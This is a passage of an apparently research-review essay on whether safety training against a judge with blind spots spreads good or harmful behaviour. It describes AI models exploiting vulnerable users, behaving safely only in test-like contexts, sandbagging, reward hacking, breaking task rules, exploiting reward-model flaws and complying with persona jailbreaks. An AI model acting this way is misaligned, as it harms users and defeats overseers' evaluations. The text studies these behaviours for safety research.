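A separate model, gpt-4.1-mini, rated how strongly each answer encouraged the harmful behaviour, and the researchers measured the gap in ratings between the two groups of users. When style was the only clue, larger models developed larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across the 11 models. In a similar therapy setting where the prompt explicitly identified vulnerable users, the correlation was −0.84, so larger models exploited users less.

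To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the smoking-style setting in three steps. They gave the chatbot a therapist's role, then added explicit descriptions of vulnerable users, and finally put both groups' messages in the same style. The therapist's role alone removed the positive correlation with model size, but the results came close to those of the therapy setting only after the third step. They concluded that larger models are better at picking up subtle clues in a user's tone and exploiting them.

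The evidence for that conclusion is incomplete because each change was added to the previous ones. No run removed the style difference while keeping the original chatbot role, so the experiment can't show how much style contributes by itself. The researchers also compared models by the largest gap at any point in training, which would tend to be higher for a model with noisier results, even with ten-step smoothing.

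As with the worthless maths answers, a low starting rate did not guarantee a low rate later. Three of the Qwen models began the therapy setting with no gap between the groups but ended far apart. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed near zero for the first half of training, then rose above the two smallest models.

### Context-conditional compliance

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a related experiment that a team led by Pin-Yu Chen presented at ICML in Seoul. The team used reinforcement learning to train models on harmful and harmless prompts in different styles. The models learned to behave safely in situations that resembled a test and unsafely in others, relying on surface features such as writing style, since an auditor might write formally and an ordinary user might make typos.

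According to IBM Research, the models came across the rewarded behaviour by chance and then repeated it more often. The team tested several exploits on base models, chat models and models that reason step by step. The account omits the compliance rates, the models' names and the details of the reward, so it supports only the claim that such behaviour can emerge.

Chen's team attributes the wider problem to flaws in the training environment, which can mislead a policy even when the reward is correct. If most harmful training prompts are formal and most harmless ones are casual, a policy could learn to refuse formal language even if the judge is perfect. It might then comply with harmful requests in casual language, and experimenters would wrongly attribute this to a blind spot in the judge. Including harmful and harmless prompts in both styles, as Khursheed and colleagues did, removes that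 shortcut.

### Reward models trained on noisy labels

Errors in a reward model's training data might also cause it to miss certain attack styles. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a method for training reward models on unreliable labels. They randomly flipped some of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, with a probability that depended on how a preliminary reward model scored each answer. They then trained one reward model directly on the flawed labels and others with various corrections, including their own method. Their method uses a small set of clean labels to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong.

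The researchers then used each reward model to train two policies, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, for 20 GRPO steps. They tested the policies on three benchmarks of jailbreak prompts, with DeepSeek-V4 Flash as the grader. On 2,000 HarmBench prompts in jailbreak templates, the Qwen policy gave safe answers 66.5% of the time after training with the uncorrected reward model and 79.4% with CleanRM. For Llama, the figures were 52.2% and 69.6%.

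Pan and colleagues give one example prompt for Qwen and one for Llama, each asking the model to play a character without moral limits. The policies trained on the uncorrected reward model and on four competing corrections complied, while the CleanRM policy refused. The researchers take this as a sign that the other reward models scored harmful answers to such prompts too highly.

Two prompts are weak evidence for that, especially since the researchers picked them. If each policy's answers were independent, the Qwen results on HarmBench would imply about a 0.17% chance that the CleanRM policy refuses a given prompt while the other five comply, or about three such prompts among the 2,000. The CleanRM policy would be the only one to comply on about 70 prompts. Real prompts differ in difficulty, so the true counts would be different, but a set this large can contain an example of almost any pattern.

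The benchmark averages are some evidence that cleaner reward models produce safer policies, but little evidence about attack style, because every test prompt was a jailbreak. A policy that refused plain harmful requests just as rarely would get the same scores. The label errors also didn't target any style, and the researchers reported no separate error rates for persona prompts.

Another doubt is that the training prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, not from a jailbreak collection. If few of them used personas, the reward models seldom scored answers to persona prompts during training. The policies' behaviour on such prompts would then depend mainly on how well refusals carried over from ordinary requests, and a reward model's flaw specific to personas would have had little effect.

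### How closely compliance followed the style

The table compares the four studies by what their rewards did and which controls they lack.

| Study | What the reward did | Harm inside and outside the style | Missing comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khursheed and colleagues | Paid for harm in mathematical form and penalised it in plain words | 82% and close to zero for the original model after 60 steps | A judge that penalises harm in both forms, and one that merely misses it in one |
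| Eshuijs and colleagues | Paid for pleasing users, some of whom wanted approval | A gap in average harm scores, with no compliance rates | A judge that scores harm the same way for all users, and a run that removes only the style difference |
| IBM Research | Not specified | Unsafe in some styles, with no rates | Not specified |
| Pan and colleagues | Scored answers with a reward model trained on noisy labels | 21–48% unsafe on HarmBench jailbreaks, with no test of plain requests | Plain requests, the untrained policies, and a reward model trained on clean labels |

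The policy's compliance was most closely tied to the style where the reward penalised complying with the same requests in plain words. That penalty probably kept the behaviour narrow, since in the opening-paragraph run the policy complied more widely until training corrected it. A real judge with a blind spot for one style would also penalise complying with plain requests, so once something pushes the policy towards harm, it could plausibly learn to comply with harmful requests in that style and refuse them in plain words. None of these studies shows whether the judge's overlooking a style is enough to push the policy towards harm.

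Adding just two arms to the maths design would answer this. In one, the judge would penalise harmful answers to both plain and rewritten requests. In the other, it would penalise harmful answers to plain requests but give every answer to a rewritten harmful request the same reward. The difference in compliance on rewritten requests would measure the transfer from a blind spot that provides no reward signal. Each 60-step run involves about 61,000 sampled answers, and Khursheed and colleagues have released their code and prompts.

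## Whether training with a blind spot changes behaviour outside it

A policy uses the same weights to answer every request, so refusals learned outside a blind spot may extend to requests inside it, and compliance rewarded inside may spread to requests outside it. A policy can show either effect without the other, and researchers have mostly studied them in separate experiments.

### Good behaviour learned on one topic

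In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour spreads from one topic to unrelated ones. They trained two models with the same reinforcement learning data for 95% of the compute. For the remaining 5%, one model got more of the standard data, and the other got health conversations with rewards for beneficial behaviour.

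They then compared the models on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. The health-trained model did better on 17, and 14 of those gains were statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. It did significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 percentage points, but the results varied a lot, as these four show (higher scores are better).

| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-trained model |
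|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in its reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The gain in the last row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Still, a small amount of training on one topic clearly changed behaviour on others. A similar carry-over could protect a policy in a harm category that its judge misses.

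Another run bears more directly on a missing category. Jagadeesh and colleagues built a mix of conversations from twelve domains, which made up 5% of the training data and was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and caution about risk. They then removed everything on health and science from the mix. The resulting model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations about as much as the model trained on the full mix. This run resembles the control in which the judge covers every category and the prompts leave out the removed one. But the other 95% of the data may have included ordinary health conversations.

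A control run tested whether the conversations alone explained the improvement. It kept the twelve-domain mix but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. The model showed no significant gain on any of ten evaluations, whereas it had improved significantly on seven with the original reward. The improvement therefore depended on what the reward favoured, so good behaviour may spread to a blind spot only if the judge rewards it clearly elsewhere.

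The experiment did not involve a judge that misses harm. Its reward favoured good behaviour on health, and nothing suggests that the standard data rewarded the opposite. If a blind spot rewarded harm, any refusals that carried over would have to persist even though training rewarded compliance. The individually reported results also concern cheating, deception and blackmail, so they don't show whether a policy would refuse a new category of harmful request.

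The health-only comparison is between the two final models, so part of the gain could come from the health data preventing damage rather than improving on the starting model. The error bars reflect variation between test samples but not between training runs.

More frequent refusals could also make a policy look safer inside a blind spot. The model trained on all twelve domains refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. On everyday chats, its refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at prompts that both models answered, the twelve-domain model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

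### A penalty that carried over to new rules

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied both kinds of spread with Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that used tools to complete simulated workflows. Each task came with a rule, such as a limit on calls to an outside service, and the policy could earn more by breaking the rule than by any strategy that kept it. A reward that measured only the work done did not detect rule-breaking and, in effect, encouraged it.

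Policies trained on this reward broke the rules more often, even when tasks where a violation earned more reward made up a minority of training. When such tasks made up 25% of the training mix, the policy committed a reward-increasing violation in 97.9% of attempts at one task after 128 updates. The violations also spread to new tasks and scenarios.

Some violations appeared on tasks where the starting model had shown none. The count for one group of these covers 36 attempts on nine tasks, or four per task. If the starting model broke a rule 20% of the time on a task, it would still show no violations in four attempts about 41% of the time. Some of these violations may therefore have come from training amplifying behaviour that was already present but rare.

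Shen also trained policies with the same reward minus 1 whenever the policy broke a rule at any point during the task. A fixed penalty makes keeping the rule the best strategy only if it exceeds the extra reward available from breaking it:

$$\lambda > V_{\text{violating}}^{*} - V_{\text{compliant}}^{*}$$

Here λ is the penalty, and the two values are the best rewards the policy can earn with and without a violation.

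A policy trained with this penalty on resource limits also followed other kinds of rules. On 32 unseen tasks where the required evidence changed along the way, it finished 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the policy trained without a penalty. Both policies completed all the work. The penalised policies also adapted when the instructions gave them wider permissions, which suggests they had learned more than just to hold back.

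The 36-point gap is between two trained policies, so it combines any benefit from the penalty with any harm from the unpenalised reward. Experimenters could match a blind spot more closely by training on both kinds of task and applying the penalty only to resource limits. The reward would then favour violations of the evidence rules, and the test would show whether the policy still tended to follow rules.

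### When improvement stops at the border

Brown and colleagues found a case where good behaviour barely spread. Besides the critic that began by trusting false health claims, they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to debate multiple-choice questions against itself. They first fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers with convincing reasoning on every topic. They then used reinforcement learning to reward whichever debater a judge favoured, over 256 steps of 128 debates each. In some runs, the judge simply checked answers against the correct one.

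The debaters were instructed to answer "A" to every health question and everything else normally. Health questions made up about 14% of the training mix, or roughly 18 debates per step. Accuracy on other topics recovered towards the model's level before fine-tuning, but accuracy on health rose much more slowly, especially with longer debates.

The bad behaviour survived even though the judges caught it. The result first looked like successful sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but the judges tended to penalise debaters that reasoned about sandbagging and tried to do it. The two debaters also agreed less often on health than on other topics, which ruled out collusion.

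To find out why, Brown and colleagues varied the share of health questions in training and repeated the runs without the instruction to fail. Each result below is an average of 12 runs with the instruction or 6 without it.

| Training questions | Told to fail on health | No such instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 14% health | Health recovers much more slowly than other topics | Both recover quickly |
| 50% health | Both recover at the same, slower rate | Both recover quickly |
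| No health | Health barely improves | Health improves almost as much as other topics |

The bottom row is the most relevant to a no-signal blind spot. Practice on other topics almost restored accuracy on health without the instruction, but did very little with it.

Brown and colleagues call this breakdown generalisation splitting. Normally, a model that learns to answer history questions correctly also gets better at health questions. Here the model began its answers to health questions by reasoning about the instruction to fail. Its history training had never included this kind of reasoning, so the habit of answering correctly didn't carry over to the answers that followed it. Generalisation also failed in the other direction, so neither topic helped the other in the runs with 50% health questions.

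Brown and colleagues did not see a split when they had the debaters write a haiku before each answer to a health question, so different text before the answer was not enough to cause one. They suspect a split occurs only if the answer depends on the earlier reasoning, but they don't have a precise definition of that dependence.

The bottom row may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the model just kept following its instructions. They told it to fail on health questions, and training on other topics never penalised it for obeying. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that splitting may not be the best explanation. They tested it on one model and one kind of task, with a behaviour that came from a prompt, and did not try realistic ways of preventing it.

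If the idea holds, refusals learned outside a blind spot should carry into it more easily when the policy reasons about requests in both places the same way. A request for a stranger's address probably leads the policy to consider harm, as a request for help with fraud does. A harmful request disguised as a maths problem may not, and gpt-oss-20b often reasoned about such requests as ordinary optimisation problems. The policy might then learn to refuse plain requests but still comply with disguised ones, even if the judge never rewarded harm. Brown and colleagues see a precedent in the *Sleeper Agents* paper, where behaviour tied to a hidden trigger survived safety training on inputs without the trigger.

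In a companion post, Brown, Kirch and colleagues explain why this carry-over matters so much when a judge is blind. For reinforcement learning to remove a behaviour directly, training must include inputs that could bring it out, and the policy must sometimes behave differently on them. The difference must change the reward, the algorithm must turn that change into an update, and the update must carry over to other inputs. In a no-signal blind spot, the difference does not change the reward, so the policy can improve only through what it learns from other requests. The post mostly leaves this route aside because it is harder to analyse.

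### Bad behaviour beyond what the reward paid for

In 2025, Anthropic researchers built a model that exploited reward-model flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). They invented 52 flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents that described these flaws as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that had those 47 flaws and was neutral about the other five.

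Training on the documents hardly changed how often the model exploited the five held-out flaws, but the later training raised the rate substantially. The researchers had removed every example answer where a held-out flaw could apply, so the model had no demonstrations to copy. Results were similar for two other sets of five held-out flaws. The model also began to exploit new flaws described in news articles in its prompt. This effect was weaker when the articles attributed the same kind of preference to others, such as mathematicians.

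The held-out flaws resemble a region where the reward gives no signal, next to one where it rewards bad behaviour, and the bad behaviour spread to them. But this spread depended heavily on knowledge from the documents. When Marks and colleagues left them out, the model showed far less of this behaviour. Chocolate in recipes and odd variable names in code have little in common except that, according to the documents, reward models score both highly. Once training had taught the model to seek high scores from reward models, it could use the documents to work out what else to do.

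A policy trained on a blinded safety judge would normally have no such list of the judge's weaknesses. It might learn that the judge accepts responses that help with stalking, but it wouldn't learn from this whether the judge also accepts responses that help with fraud. The Anthropic result may be more relevant to a judge with publicly known weaknesses, because descriptions of them could end up in the policy's pretraining data.

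In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who included some of the original researchers, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with the same documents. They replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair. The model again learned to exploit the five held-out flaws. It took up new flaws described in a prompt only slightly more than it took up other people's preferences, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

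Training the same model only to imitate high-scoring answers made it exploit the held-out flaws less than it had after reading the documents. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter may have left in some answers where the model could have used a held-out flaw but didn't, and imitating those answers would teach it not to exploit the flaw. If so, a few examples of good behaviour outside the rewarded region could be enough to stop exploitation from spreading there.

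Harm categories have more in common than recipes and variable names do. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) found that rewarding harmful answers in one category increased them in other categories almost as much as in the rewarded category. The main exception was a model trained on privacy.

### Cheating that spreads to new tasks

Cheating can also spread to new tasks without any documents about it. In 2026, two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, learned to cheat on a varied set of coding tasks with exploitable rewards. They then cheated more often in new environments built differently from the training ones. The spread was uneven and strongest on tasks similar to the training ones. Reward hacking caused almost no increase in broader misconduct on tests of behaviour such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. The models may have learned a collection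 of tricks without becoming more harmful generally.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a wider effect in a simple open-source environment, with results averaged over four or five training runs per setting. Reward hacking made the models more misaligned both in a setup that relied on prompts and after training on documents meant to prevent this spread. The effect was smaller when the training prompts told the model to cheat, a method called inoculation prompting. The coding experiment with Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b used a different environment and also differed in its use of prompts or documents, so either difference might explain the disagreement.

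A blind-spot test may need to measure more than compliance with harmful requests in other categories. A policy that learns to exploit its judge could start exploiting rewards in unrelated tasks while still refusing harmful requests.

### What might keep the effects confined

If the judge gives no signal in its blind spot, training creates little new bad behaviour that could spread outside it, so the main uncertainty is how far refusals spread into it. If the judge rewards harm in its blind spot, harmful behaviour can spread outside, but the judge still penalises harmful answers there. The Anthropic experiment had no such penalty for its held-out flaws.

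How strongly the judge's scores counteract a leak depends on how often the policy writes harmful answers outside the blind spot. Suppose each training step has 32 groups of eight answers, with three groups answering requests inside the blind spot and 29 answering other harmful requests. If the policy complies with 20% of requests inside the blind spot, about 83% of those groups contain at least one harmful answer, so about 2.5 groups per step encourage harm. The table shows how many groups discourage it outside the blind spot.

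| Compliance outside | Groups with a harmful answer | Groups per step that discourage harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 2.2 |
| 5% | 34% | 9.8 |

When the policy rarely complies with harmful requests outside the blind spot, training can reward compliance inside it about as often as it penalises compliance outside, even though the blind spot covers under a tenth of the requests. If compliance spreads and reaches 5% outside the blind spot, the penalties become four times as common, so the spread may correct itself, as it did in the opening-paragraph run described earlier.

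Experimenters could measure a leak without this correction by leaving a few harm categories out of training in every arm and reporting transfer for them separately. If compliance rises in those categories but not in the trained ones, the policy has become more prone to cause harm, and training against the judge is suppressing this only in the trained categories.

The type of blind spot probably matters as well. An attack style has a surface feature that can keep compliance confined to the blind spot, as happened in the maths experiment of Khursheed and colleagues. A harm category often has no such marker, and its requests may look much like those in neighbouring categories. That similarity should help refusals learned in those categories spread into the blind spot, but it could also help compliance spread beyond it.

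The starting policy can matter as much as the judge. In *Countdown-Code*, models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained cheating, and reinforcement learning then amplified the cheating and spread it beyond the original task. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a policy with one overall aim may lose a bad behaviour everywhere if training corrects it in one place. A policy that misbehaves for different reasons in different places may keep some of its bad behaviours. By the same reasoning, a policy that complies for a single reason might spread harm more widely once a blind spot rewards it.

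A second OpenAI experiment gives some evidence that the starting policy affects how far harmful behaviour spreads beyond the area it was trained in. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. One had already been through the training on beneficial behaviour in twelve domains, and the other had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

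| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Model trained on beneficial behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour guidelines | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models got much worse on health, but the damage spread much less in the model trained on beneficial behaviour. The other model had no reinforcement learning at all, so the comparison does not show that training on beneficial behaviour in particular made the difference. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that extensive reinforcement learning of any kind might make existing behaviour harder to change. The harmful training was supervised fine-tuning on bad advice, so a policy that finds harmful answers for itself while training under a faulty judge could behave differently.
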